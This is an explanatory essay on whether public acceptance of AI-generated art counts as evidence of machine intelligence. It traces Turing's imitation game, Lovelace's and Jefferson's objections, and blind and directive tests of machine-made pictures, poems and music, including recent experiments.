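# Public acceptance of AI-generated art as evidence of machine intelligence

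## What did Turing propose, and how did art enter the argument?

AI-generated art means pictures, poems, music and other works that a computer program produces, usually in response to a typed request. People often cannot tell these works from human ones, and often like them, yet many value the same work less when they learn that a machine made it. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what these reactions show. Some think that public acceptance of a machine's pictures is some evidence that the machine is intelligent, much as it would be for a human painter. Others think the reactions are evidence about the public, or about the people who built and used the program, but not about whether the machine is intelligent.

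The argument predates AI art programs and goes back to 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether people can tell a machine from a human. Poetry was part of the discussion from the start, because a prominent critic had just named the sonnet as something that would separate brains from machines.

### The imitation game

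Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to answer it in that form. If the meaning of "think" depends on how people ordinarily use the word, then the answer should come from something like a Gallup poll, which Turing thought absurd. Some of the later argument over machine art nevertheless treats something very like a poll as evidence. Turing replaced the question with a game.

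In the first version of Turing's game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. They communicate in typed text, ideally by teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, though insisting that she is the woman does little good because the man can type the same thing. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing replaced the original question, whether machines can think, with whether the interrogator will now be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, so the contest is between a machine and a human. People now call this arrangement the Turing test.

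The interrogator may ask about anything that can be put into words, but he may not see, touch or hear the contestants or demand a practical demonstration, because Turing wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones. The specimen questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess. The interrogator first asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying he never could write poetry. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after half a minute the witness answers 105,621, which is too low by a hundred. So a contestant can do well in the game without any artistic gift, as many people would, and a machine may bluff. In a BBC radio discussion two years later, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), Turing explicitly allowed the machine tricks such as pauses and spelling mistakes, and he replaced the single interrogator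 with a jury whose members were not to be experts about machines.

Turing did not mean the game as a definition of thinking. In his introduction to the paper in Turing and Copeland's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (2004), the philosopher Jack Copeland points to a passage where Turing concedes that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet be so unlike a person that it would lose. Only success was therefore supposed to count as evidence about whether a machine thinks.

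### The 70 per cent forecast

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, programmers would have computers playing the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Blind guessing would give the interrogator a 50 per cent chance.

This is a guess about how far the engineering would have got by a certain date. Nothing in the passage supports the common reading of it as a pass mark, by which a machine is intelligent if it fools 30 per cent of the judges. Where Turing did indicate how to score the game, he named a different standard, the rate of wrong verdicts when a man plays against a woman. Copeland accordingly treats the man-woman game as part of the scoring procedure. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges disagrees. In The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*,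 he calls the man-woman game an irrelevance that spoils the argument, since a man who wins it has not become a woman, whereas Turing claimed that a good enough imitation of intelligence is as good as the real thing. The analogy is awkward, but Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly "as often", which is hard to read as anything other than a comparison of error rates. On neither reading does 70 per cent set the standard. Hodges's distinction between sex and intelligence also raises the question of whether a perfect imitation of an artist would be an artist or only resemble one.

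Some commentators have reported the forecast backwards, as a claim that computers would deceive the interrogator 70 per cent of the time. In the 1952 discussion, the mathematician Max Newman asked how long it would be before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing answered at least 100 years. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher writing in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, cites this reply as evidence against the idea that he expected a machine to pass around the year 2000. The reply is reasonably consistent with the 1950 forecast if Turing was predicting a decent showing in a short game.

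In the same paragraph of the 1950 paper, Turing made a second prediction, less famous and closer to the subject of machine art. He thought that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He stated this prediction about public acceptance separately from the game and did not offer it as a reason for believing that machines think.

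### Lovelace on originating

Nearly half of the 1950 paper consists of objections and replies, and it is through two of the objections that art comes in.

The older one comes from Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 translated and annotated an account of the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. To guard against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do, Lovelace (1843) wrote in *Notes by the Translator* that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could perform any task for which people could give it instructions. In an earlier note, she suggested that the engine might compose elaborate music of any length or complexity if someone could express the relations of pitched sounds in a form it could operate on. Her notes therefore allow that a machine could make music, but they attribute any originality to the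 people who instruct it.

Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence of machines that think for themselves, but added that this did not rule them out. He argued that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked any other digital machine, including one with whatever property she thought was missing. He answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain his own original work did not simply grow out of what he was taught. Others complained that machines never take us by surprise, and Turing replied that they surprised him very often, mostly because he had done his calculations in a hurry.

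The last reply is the weakest, because a roulette wheel surprises people too, and surprise that results from careless arithmetic is due to the person who did the arithmetic. Turing expected a critic to object that the surprise came from a creative mental act of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes such an act whether the source is a man, a book or a machine. That seems right, but it shows only that the audience's contribution is not a problem specific to machines, not that the machine contributed anything.

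Turing gave a better reply to Lovelace the following year in a radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951). He granted that her remark described how people then used computers, with a mathematician planning the whole procedure in advance. But he argued that people can give orders without knowing what will come of them, just as they can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a programme led to something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something. Requiring the result to be interesting excludes results that are merely unpredictable, such as the hundredth spin of a roulette wheel. Turing did not settle how to divide the originality between the machine and its programmers, and that question remains open.

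### Jefferson's sonnet

The other challenge came from Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, where Turing worked. In a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949, which the *British Medical Journal* printed as "The Mind of Mechanical Man", Jefferson set a condition for agreeing that machine equals brain. As Turing quotes him, a machine would have to produce a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", not by a lucky arrangement of symbols, and know that it had written it. It would also have to feel pleasure at its successes and grief when its valves fused, not merely signal these feelings, which would be "an easy contrivance".

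Jefferson's demand was more about what caused the poem than about the poem itself. Even if a machine wrote sonnets that deceived every reader, he would have had no reason to change his mind.

*The Times* reported the lecture and asked Turing to respond. He is supposed to have replied that he would not draw the line even at sonnets, though he thought the comparison slightly unfair because another machine would get more out of a machine's sonnet than a person would. The remark circulates mostly at second hand. *Newspaper articles about AI in The Times in 1949*, a mailing-list post that repeats it, was written by someone who could not find the original article. The remark may well have been a joke. Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, credit Jefferson's lecture with inspiring the 1950 paper. That is probably too strong, since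 Turing had sketched a version of the test for chess players in a 1948 report, but the sonnet argument he now had to answer did come from Jefferson.

His considered reply has two parts. First, he followed the demand for felt emotion to its logical conclusion. If the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, then the only way to be sure a man thinks is to be that man. Few people will accept this about their neighbours. Instead, they follow what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he was confident that Jefferson would rather accept the imitation game than give up that convention.

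Second, he pointed out that a version of the game was already in everyday use as the viva voce, an oral examination to find out whether a candidate understands something or has only learned it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined one for a machine that has written a sonnet whose first line compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well or better, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The machine agrees that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's jovial clubman, reminds it of Christmas in a way. The examiner remarks that Christmas is a winter's day and that Pickwick would surely not mind the comparison. The machine doubts that the examiner is serious and says that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

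The line is Shakespeare's, so the quality of the verse is no evidence of the machine's intelligence. All the evidence is in its answers. The first takes an ear for metre, and the second a sense of what is flattering. The third requires the machine to separate the literal meaning of a phrase from what people use it to mean, and to notice that the examiner is being perverse. A sonnet alone would show none of these abilities. Turing more or less admits this, since he took Jefferson's "easy contrivance" to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on, which could not answer questions about the poem.

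Such replies go a long way toward answering Jefferson on understanding, since a machine that kept them up for an hour would be hard to dismiss as a parrot. They do less to answer him on feeling, because a witness could explain why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day without ever having wanted anything. Turing's first argument was meant to close that gap by leaving his opponent only solipsism, the view that one can be sure of no mind but one's own. But a person can doubt that a machine has feelings without being a solipsist, and Jefferson took something like this position in the 1952 discussion. He said that man is essentially a chemical machine, subject to hunger, fatigue and sexual urges, and that he himself liked some pictures and some music, and was bored by others, for reasons that lay in personal history and heredity. Someone who thinks this can credit other people with feelings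 because they share his glands and nerves, without crediting a machine that lacks them. An oral examination will not settle whether glands and nerves are what matters.

### The conversational test since 2025

Machines can now pass a short form of the test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid volunteers from the online platform Prolific. The interrogator exchanged messages with a human and an AI system on a split screen for five minutes, then had to name the human. Each participant played eight rounds, and the final analysis covered 1,023 games. Earlier studies had mostly used an easier design in which the interrogator talks to only one witness. In the few three-party tests, interrogators had spotted older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

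| System | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of written instructions to answer like an introverted nineteen-year-old who knows internet culture, uses some slang and does not pretend to know much. With it, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more often than chance. They were right only 27 per cent of the time, far below Turing's 70 per cent, so on this evidence his forecast has come true, some twenty-five years late. Both models are now old, and stronger ones have followed.

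Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from 1966, to check that interrogators were paying attention. Among the Prolific participants, it won 27 per cent of its games. If 30 per cent had really been Turing's pass mark for intelligence, ELIZA would have come within three points of it. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

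In their five minutes, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, so close questioning of the kind Turing imagined over the sonnet seems to have been rare. They most often based their verdicts on style, and one of the better guides to a correct verdict was that a witness did *not* know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence, though they allow it some weight alongside other evidence. They are less worried that the result depends on a persona that people wrote, because ELIZA also owed its performance to its programmer, and they see no meaningful difference between crediting the model and crediting the prompt. That is fair if the question is whether a machine can stand in for a person, but less obviously fair if the question is whose cleverness produced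 the result, which is often what people want to know about pictures.

### Four meanings of acceptance

Public "acceptance" of machine art can mean at least four things, and an invented case shows how they differ. Suppose a town library hangs twenty pictures without the artists' names. Ines made one of them, a picture of a ferry at a quay in fog, by typing a description into an image generator and choosing the one she liked from two hundred results. The other nineteen are paintings by local people. Visitors mark on a slip any picture they think a machine made, and the one they would most like to take home.

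Visitors mark the ferry picture as machine-made no more often than they mark the paintings. A work *passes* if people in a blind test take it for human work, or can tell it apart hardly better than by guessing. More visitors also want the ferry picture than any other, which is a sign of *liking*. Liking means rating a work highly or choosing it as a favourite, whatever one believes about its maker, so a visitor who correctly guessed that a machine made the ferry picture could still like it.

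Then the librarian puts up a card explaining where the picture came from, and people start to argue about who chose the fog and the dull green of the hull. Some say Ines, who asked for fog and threw out the other 199 versions. Others say the programmers, or a painter of harbours whose work was among the images the program learned from. Hardly anyone says the program. This argument is about *credit*, which means holding a particular maker responsible for the creative choices in a work. The library committee, knowing all this, decides that the picture is not art and takes it down. The committee is refusing *recognition*, which means granting a work or its maker the standing of art or artist while knowing that a machine made it.

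The ferry picture has passed as human work and people like it, but the machine has almost no credit and no recognition. If the committee had instead bought the picture as the work of a machine artist, with the card already up, and visitors had found it ugly and obviously artificial, the machine would have had recognition, but the picture would not have passed or been liked.

Turing's game tests whether a machine can pass as human, and Lovelace's remark is about whether it deserves credit for what it produces. Jefferson required that feelings cause the work, and a machine could gain all four kinds of acceptance without having those feelings. The library visitors had much less information than Turing's examiner, who could ask questions. They saw only a picture and a slip of paper, and never asked anyone about the ferry.

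## How has the Turing test been adapted to art?

Most adaptations of Turing's test to art keep the maker hidden but drop the questions. A judge looks at a picture or listens to a piece of music and says whether a person or a machine made it. This is easier to run than a conversation and closer to how people usually encounter art, without the artist present. But in Turing's sonnet example, all the evidence came from the witness's answers, so a judge who can't ask questions has to find evidence elsewhere. Several researchers have doubted that this is possible and have designed tests in which the judge makes requests.

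### Noll's Mondrian

Noll (1966) reported an early experiment of the simpler kind in *Human or Machine*. Piet Mondrian's "Composition With Lines" (1917) is a black-and-white painting of short vertical and horizontal bars that fill a rough circle. Noll, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, programmed a computer to scatter similar bars at random inside a circle. Each bar was equally likely to be vertical or horizontal, its length and width varied at random within limits, and bars near the top were shorter, as in the painting. Noll adjusted the program by trial and error until the result looked reasonably like the Mondrian. He then photocopied both pictures, so that print quality would not reveal which was which, and showed the copies to 100 people, nearly all employees of the Laboratories. They said which picture they thought the computer had drawn and which they preferred.

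Only 28 of the 100 people identified the computer picture, and 59 preferred it. The picture passed, since most people took it for the human work, but it was distinguishable from the Mondrian. If people had seen no difference, about half would have guessed right. Since 72 guessed wrong, they must have seen a difference and misread it. The Mondrian was more orderly, and many of them, especially the clerks, typists and secretaries, expected order from a computer and randomness from an artist. A machine can therefore pass because its judges have a mistaken idea of machines, and it may stop passing when they learn more, even if its pictures stay the same.

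Technical staff did better than the others, with 35 per cent correct against 13 per cent. Noll printed a chi-square statistic of 149.8 for this comparison, which cannot be right because the statistic for a two-by-two table cannot exceed the number of people, here 100. Recalculating it from his percentages gives about 4, which is only just significant at the conventional 5 per cent level. The evidence that people preferred the computer picture is also weak, since 59 out of 100 is significant at that level only on a one-sided test.

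Noll wrote that the computer "functioned only as a medium" under the control of a program he had written, and that people do not generally think a jury can determine artistic merit. The photocopies also lost the painting's size and brushwork, so people were comparing two patterns, not two works of art. He thought that with more programming he could produce a pair that nobody could tell apart, but that testing people on it would not reveal much. That seems right, since nobody could tell two photocopies of the Mondrian apart either.

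### Tests of the output alone

In 2001 Marcus Pearce and Geraint Wiggins proposed a general version of this kind of experiment for music, which they called the discrimination test. As Pease and Colton describe it in *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity* (2011), people hear passages by a machine and by human composers and try to say which are which. The passages may all be in one style, such as Bach's, or cover a wider range. The program passes if listeners cannot tell its music from the human music. Pearce and Wiggins wanted an objective test that a program could fail, and theirs did fail in their own experiments, because listeners could pick out machine pieces that were either too strange or too predictable.

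Passing this test means that the experiment found no difference, and a small enough experiment will miss almost any difference. If listeners get seven answers out of ten right, that could easily be luck, whereas 700 out of 1,000 could not.

In 2009, Christopher Ariza distinguished two tests that people had been grouping together as musical Turing tests, and *Generative Music Evaluation* (Loughran and O'Neill, 2016) summarises both. In the *musical directive toy test*, the judge gives the same instruction (a style or something more abstract) to two hidden composers, one human and one machine, and then decides which piece is the human's. In the *musical output toy test*, the judge gives no instruction and only hears what the composers produce. The word "toy" comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who held that Turing's test covers everything a mind can do and that a test of only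 part of this is a toy. Noll's experiment was an output test that used pictures instead of music.

The directive test is harder to prepare for, because the judge can ask for something the programmers did not expect. But the judge does not discuss the work with its maker in either version, and the verdict may depend as much on taste as on reasoning. Ariza concluded that such tests do more to explore the limits of musical judgement than to advance music-making programs.

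Two trials in the lecture notes of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meeting 24, Discussion* support him. Ray Kurzweil gave 16 judges a 28-question test on poems by people and by his own program. They got 48 per cent right, and he took such results to mean that machines would soon pass one specialised Turing test after another. The composer David Soldier ran a similar test without a machine. He recorded children aged two to nine playing instruments they did not know how to play, and asked five musically sophisticated adults to tell the recordings from free jazz. They were right in five of eight trials, which are too few to show much. The difficulty of a test that judges only output depends heavily on the genre, and nobody would conclude from a pass here that the children had mastered free jazz.

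### The Dartmouth contests

Dartmouth College in New Hampshire began holding public contests of this kind in 2016. The organisers explained the rules in The Conversation's *Looking for art in artificial intelligence*. Entrants in the sonnet and short-story categories had to submit a complete program, which would then receive a noun phrase such as "dog" or "cheese grater" and write something from it. Ideally it could write endlessly many works from the same phrase. This made the contest a weak form of directive test, and it stopped entrants from sending in their program's one lucky poem. The organisers did, however, plan to screen out obviously mechanical work before the judges saw anything. One of them, the mathematician Dan Rockmore, thought the sonnet a natural choice because its rules of rhythm and rhyme already amount to an algorithm that people carry out, as he told Undark's *Can a Computer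 Be Creative?*

To pass, an entry had to persuade a majority of the judges that a person had written it. According to Dartmouth's *Competition Results! Announced May 18th, 2016* (2016), each sonnet judge read six human sonnets and four from two programs, and every judge identified all ten correctly. The story judges each read eight human stories and three machine ones, and one judge mistook a machine story for a human one. There was no first prize for the story programs, and the runner-up shuffled sentences its programmer had written, so if it had passed, most of the credit would have been hers.

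The dance music programs came closer to passing. Three human DJs and three programs each played for ten minutes, out of sight, while more than 100 people danced and voted by text message. The programs received 39, 38 and 28 per cent "human" votes, short of the 50 per cent required, though one program had reached 50 per cent in an earlier online poll. The announcement includes no figures for the human DJs. A score of 39 per cent would be respectable if dancers had called the human DJs human only 55 per cent of the time, and Turing's own comparison of error rates would have shown this. A majority rule is also crude for a panel of three, because half of all entries would pass if the judges tossed coins.

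In 2017 the contest added musical accompaniment and dance. The Neukom Institute's *Awards Announced for 2017 Turing Tests in Creative Arts* (2017) lists only one entry that passed, Music Plus One, a program that plays along with a human musician. Nobody entered the story category. For the third contest the organisers added limericks, children's stories and short verse of any kind. Rockmore said in Dartmouth's *New Turing Tests* (2017) that earlier judges had only guessed who wrote a piece and had not commented on its merit, but that the new verse category would be judged for artistry.

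### Boden's criterion

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden applied the Turing test to art in *The Turing test and artistic creativity* (2010). In her version, a program passes if its work is indistinguishable from a human's "and/or" people see it as having as much aesthetic value. Because of the "or", a program can pass with pictures that everyone recognises as machine-made, as long as people value them as highly as human ones.

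Boden argued that programs had already passed "behaviourally" by this criterion, sometimes at a world-class level. Her examples include Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON, which had been exhibited in galleries around the world, and David Cope's music program Emmy, whose imitations of Mozart were performed in concert halls. She also cited a display of changing coloured stripes that hung alongside work by Rothko in an exhibition honouring famous artists, and wrote that she did not know what would count if that did not. To show that some of the work was also indistinguishable from human work, she mentioned critics who admired a piece but withdrew their praise when they learned that a machine had made it.

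The exhibitions are better evidence that computer art has gained recognition than that it can pass for human work, since a gallery that presents a work as computer-made has not been fooled. The only evidence here that computer art has passed a blind test is anecdotes about critics.

### Pease and Colton's objections

Pease and Colton work in computational creativity, the branch of AI that tries to build creative programs. They think Boden's criterion is useful but should not be called a Turing test, because it confuses creativity with cultural impact. Their example is *Starfish*, an exhibit in London's Millennium Dome. A computer-generated starfish seemed to be trapped inside a glass table and responded to visitors' movements and sounds. The exhibit meets Boden's criterion, yet people conceived it, designed it and judged when it was good enough, and the software did nothing that anyone would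 call imaginative. Boden's best reply is that she claimed only that the test was passed behaviourally. Her paper goes on to ask whether computers can be creative at all and questions the arguments that they cannot, which would be unnecessary if passing settled the matter. This answers the charge of confusion, but it also means that passing is not evidence of creativity without a further argument.

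They also object that none of these tests lets the judge interact with the program, which they regard as the main strength of Turing's original. This objection is weak against tests that assess only the works, since people judge novels and paintings all the time without questioning whoever made them. It is strong against tests meant to assess the maker. A prize jury reading anonymous manuscripts does not interview the writers, but it can assume they are people with minds, and the judge in a Turing test cannot.

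A test based on imitation also seems a poor way to find originality. Pease and Colton point out that a photo filter can make a snapshot look remarkably Impressionist without any innovation, and they worry that researchers will build machines that produce pastiche. Pearce and Wiggins make the good point that much creative work takes place within an existing style. They cite the psychologist Alan Garnham's observation that the composers of the great symphonies did not invent the symphony. Their listeners also spotted machine-composed pieces that were too predictable, so conforming to the style was not enough to pass. But the listeners spotted pieces that were too strange as well, so this defense does not cover someone who invents a style. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, still treat it as an open question whether writing chorales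 in Bach's manner is creative. They add that studies evaluate music programs so inconsistently that nobody can really compare the results.

The objection about context is that if who made a work affects how creative it is, a blind test withholds information the judge needs. For example, a reviewer for a poetry magazine that hid its authors' names said she would find a poem about childbirth rather mediocre if a mother had written it, but insightful if a man had. But blinding also protects a work from prejudice, and Boden's critics who withdrew their praise are a reason to want that protection. Pease and Colton themselves acknowledge that there are good arguments for blind review. An experimenter could collect a blind verdict first and an informed one afterwards.

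The test can also penalise styles that are creative but not human, or not typically human. A child's drawing is easy to tell from an adult's, and a lawn decorated by a bowerbird from one decorated by a person, but it would be absurd to call the child or the bird less creative for that reason alone. Pease and Colton think the same should hold for machines. Loughran and O'Neill go further and want to measure a program's success independently of human opinion, which makes it hard to say why its output should count as good music. Boden's version of the test answers much of this objection, because its "or" lets a recognisably mechanical picture pass on its value. Turing, moreover, treated only success as evidence, so a machine that fails because of its non-human style has not been shown to lack anything. The objection does show that the test is a bad measure of progress, and Pease and Colton mainly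 wanted a test for measuring progress.

They also worry about trickery. AARON adds random wobbles to its lines to make them look hand-drawn, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suspected that this simple trick was a large part of why people credited the program with artistic insight. A judge who can only look at the drawing has little defence against such tricks, which is another reason to let judges ask questions.

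Here is roughly what Pease and Colton would ask a hidden artist to do:

- draw something in the style of Picasso;
- change the rules of Impressionism and draw something in the new style;
- draw something that reflects its feelings about the war in Afghanistan;
- draw something warm;
- show its best painting and explain why it is good;
- say who or what has influenced its work;
- say how its work fits into the wider artistic community.

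They suggested translating the requests into whatever language the program understood, so that the result would not depend on how well it understood English. They wrote that no system in 2011 was anywhere close to passing, and gave this as another reason not to use the test yet.

In its place, Pease and Colton proposed two models, one for describing what a program does and one for measuring its effect on an audience. The first distinguishes programs that produce only a work from those that also produce the idea behind it, a standard for judging it, or an account of why it was worth making. For the second, each member of an audience reports a change in well-being between −1 and +1. Popularity is the average of these reports, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and divisiveness is their average distance from the mean. If half the audience loves a picture (+1) and half hates it (−1), its popularity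 is 0.5 and its divisiveness is 1. If everyone is indifferent (0), its popularity is still 0.5, but its divisiveness is 0. Pease and Colton keep these measures of impact separate from their description of the program's creative acts.

### The two Lovelace tests

Other tests drop the requirement that a machine fool a judge. In 2001, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complained that the structure of Turing's test encourages people to build tricks. They proposed making the machine's designer the judge. An artificial agent passes their Lovelace Test if its designer cannot explain how it produced an output. The agent must be able to repeat the process, which rules out a hardware fault, and anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources must also be unable to explain the output.

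The Lovelace Test requires much more than the surprise Turing said machines often gave him, because the programmer must also be unable to explain how the machine produced its output. Loughran and O'Neill explain that a program that composes by random variation and selection may produce tunes its programmer could never have predicted, but the programmer can still explain how it produced them. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that the test is unbeatable, because anyone able to build the agent could, with enough time, work out where the output came from. Oddly, a machine could also pass the test and later fail it only because its designer had studied it further, yet we do not usually think a painter's work is less creative once a biographer has traced it to her teachers.

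Modern neural networks might pass the test too easily, because their designers often cannot explain particular outputs. Bringsjord responded to this problem in an interview in *Thinking Machines?* (2020), from Mind Matters, an outlet that argues for human exceptionalism. He said that when a network learns to play Go or keep a car in its lane, we already know what function it is meant to compute, and the function is relatively simple, so it doesn't matter that we don't know how the network arrived at it. He said a novel of the right sort would impress him, once he had checked that it contained no stored passages.

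His reply does not apply well to image generators. Nobody can write down the function that turns a request into a good picture, and Bringsjord himself says that we have no algorithm for writing sentences like Flannery O'Connor's. Whether such a generator passes depends on how detailed an explanation has to be, and the test sets no standard for this.

Riedl's replacement, Lovelace 2.0, is easier to apply. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and any constraints that can be expressed in ordinary language. The agent passes if the evaluator judges that the result is the right type of work and meets every constraint. A referee who knows the type of work can veto constraints that an average person could not realistically meet. Riedl's example is a love story that includes an alien abduction and a talking cat, and in which the girl, not the boy, saves the world.

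The evaluator knows that the agent is a machine and may do everything possible to defeat it. Beauty does not count, and the work need not be better than an unskilled person could manage. The test is therefore not blind, and it does not measure whether people like the work. Riedl thinks it can test intelligence, because writing stories to order takes common sense, planning and an understanding of what other people think and feel. Making pictures to order may require less of this, though depicting a woman who has just realised that she is on the wrong ferry requires a good deal.

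To compare agents, Riedl has each evaluator give a series of challenges, the first with one constraint, the second with two, and so on until the agent fails. The agent's score is the number of the challenge at which it failed, averaged over all evaluators, and there is no pass mark.

### One image generator, six tests

Suppose we now gave all of these tests to the generator Ines used for her ferry picture. The results below are invented but plausible for a current model.

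| Test | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination test, adapted to pictures | Fifty harbour scenes straight from the generator hang among fifty paintings, and visitors sort 65 per cent of the pictures correctly | Fails |
| Boden's criterion | The same visitors rate the two groups equally highly | Passes on value alone |
| Directive test, adapted to pictures | A judge asks the generator and a hidden painter for a quick pencil sketch of a ferry, and over many rounds is right half the time | Passes |
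| Lovelace Test | The designers can describe the training and reproduce the ferry picture exactly, but cannot say why the hull is green | Unclear |
| Lovelace 2.0 | Three evaluators add constraints until the generator fails, at the seventh, ninth and eleventh challenges | Scores 9 |
| Pease and Colton's requests | The generator draws something warm but cannot say who influenced it | Fails |

The ferry picture passed in the library, but the generator fails the discrimination test because nobody has removed its worst pictures. It then passes the directive test because a rough sketch hides the glossy finish that showed its other pictures were AI-generated. The score of 9 slightly overstates its performance, since Riedl's formula counts the challenge the agent failed, and the generator completed eight on average. A claim that an image model has "passed the Turing test for art" is therefore close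 to meaningless unless the person making it names the test and says who chose the pictures.

### Can a judge now question the artist?

The last failure in the table is easy to fix. A conversational model that can also produce pictures will accept all seven of Pease and Colton's requests and talk fluently about its influences. Their remark that no system was anywhere close is out of date, at least as far as taking the test goes.

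A model's answers about its art may not show that understanding guided the work. In Turing's oral examination, the witness who defended the sonnet had supposedly written it, but a conversational model can give an equally good account of a picture it did not make. An examiner could check for this by showing the model a stranger's painting, telling it that the painting is its own, and asking why it made the sky so pale. If it explains that choice as readily as those in its own pictures, its explanations show that it understands pictures but not that this understanding guided its own. People also invent reasons after the fact, so a better examination would compare what the model says with what it makes. The examiner could ask what it would change to make a ferry in its picture seem to be leaving instead of arriving, then have it make a new picture and check whether those changes appear and have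 the intended effect.

Even a good performance on a Turing test would not end the argument over machine intelligence. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a three-way dispute about tests based on ordinary conversation. Some people think language models have passed and therefore show signs of intelligence, others agree that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and others deny that they have passed.

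In music, a judge can test a machine by playing with it. In *Maxine's Turing Test*, Banerji studied how improvising musicians interact with a program that plays alongside them. Unlike someone listening to a finished recording, an improviser can change direction suddenly and hear whether the program follows. Banerji was at least as interested in learning how musicians understand improvisation as in grading the program.

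In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) pointed out that text-to-image models could supply the interaction missing from Boden's version, since a judge could give the same instructions to a model and a human artist and compare the results. This would be Ariza's directive test with pictures. But Gajewska's 46 judges, Polish master's students in cognitive or computer science, gave no instructions. They picked the machine-made picture from each of five pairs, then judged three more pictures one at a time. Gajewska calls the single-picture version "viva voce", though the judges could not ask anything. Under some conditions, they did no better than chance.

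Most of the machine pictures were ones OpenAI had published to show off its DALL-E 2 model, which is now several generations old. Gajewska used finished pictures because the quality of a generated image varies with the wording of the request, and a good one often takes several attempts. This made the comparison of pictures cleaner, but it hid the failed attempts that judges would have seen if they had given the instructions themselves.

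## Can people tell machine art from human art?

In blind tests, people are usually a little better than chance at telling machine-made pictures from human ones. Results range from slightly under 50 to about 85 per cent correct, and much of the difference comes from how the experimenters chose the pictures. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests that show people only the output.

### Alexander's fifty pictures

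In autumn 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked his readers to sort fifty pictures into human and AI work, and about 11,000 people did. He had planned forty pictures, five human and five AI in each of four styles: Renaissance, nineteenth-century, abstract or modern, and digital. Makers of AI art then sent him so many good submissions that he enlarged the set to 24 human and 26 AI pictures.

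Alexander explained how he chose the pictures in Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* The human pictures included paintings by Domenichino, Gauguin and Basquiat as well as recent digital illustrations. He avoided pictures that were obviously human, such as those with legible text or tangles of wrestling bodies, which the generators of the time handled badly. He excluded AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and avoided most of those in the familiar style of OpenAI's DALL-E. The remaining pictures tested whether people could spot AI art from subtle differences in style and quality. Alexander acknowledged that this selection made the test unrepresentative of the AI pictures people normally see.

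The mean score was 60.6 per cent and the median 60, about what someone would average by knowing the answer for ten of the pictures and tossing a coin for the other forty. Whether that is "hardly better than guessing" is a matter of judgement. Alexander wrote that AI artists pass "with room to spare", because on average 40 per cent of people took each AI picture for human work, well above the 30 per cent often mistaken for Turing's pass mark.

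Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the full response file, which holds 542,208 judgments by 11,123 people. Respondents had described their own familiarity with both kinds of art, and it made a modest difference to how many pictures they got right:

| Familiarity | With human art | With AI art |
|---|---|---|
| Basically none | 59.0% | 58.1% |
| Occasional | 60.1% | 60.9% |
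| Regular | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Self-described expert | 66.9% | 63.9% |

People who regularly generate or critique AI images did about as well as people who regularly look at human art. Only 63 respondents called themselves experts in AI art, so their slightly lower score is weak evidence of a real difference. In Alexander's own figures, professional artists scored 66 per cent, people who hated AI art scored 64 per cent, and professional artists who hated it scored 68 per cent.

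One digital artist who tried an early version told him what she looked for. In an AI picture of a ruined gateway that he particularly liked, she found ornaments that did not look like a worn-down version of anything, and a door on one side with no matching door on the other. She said that human artists leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be.

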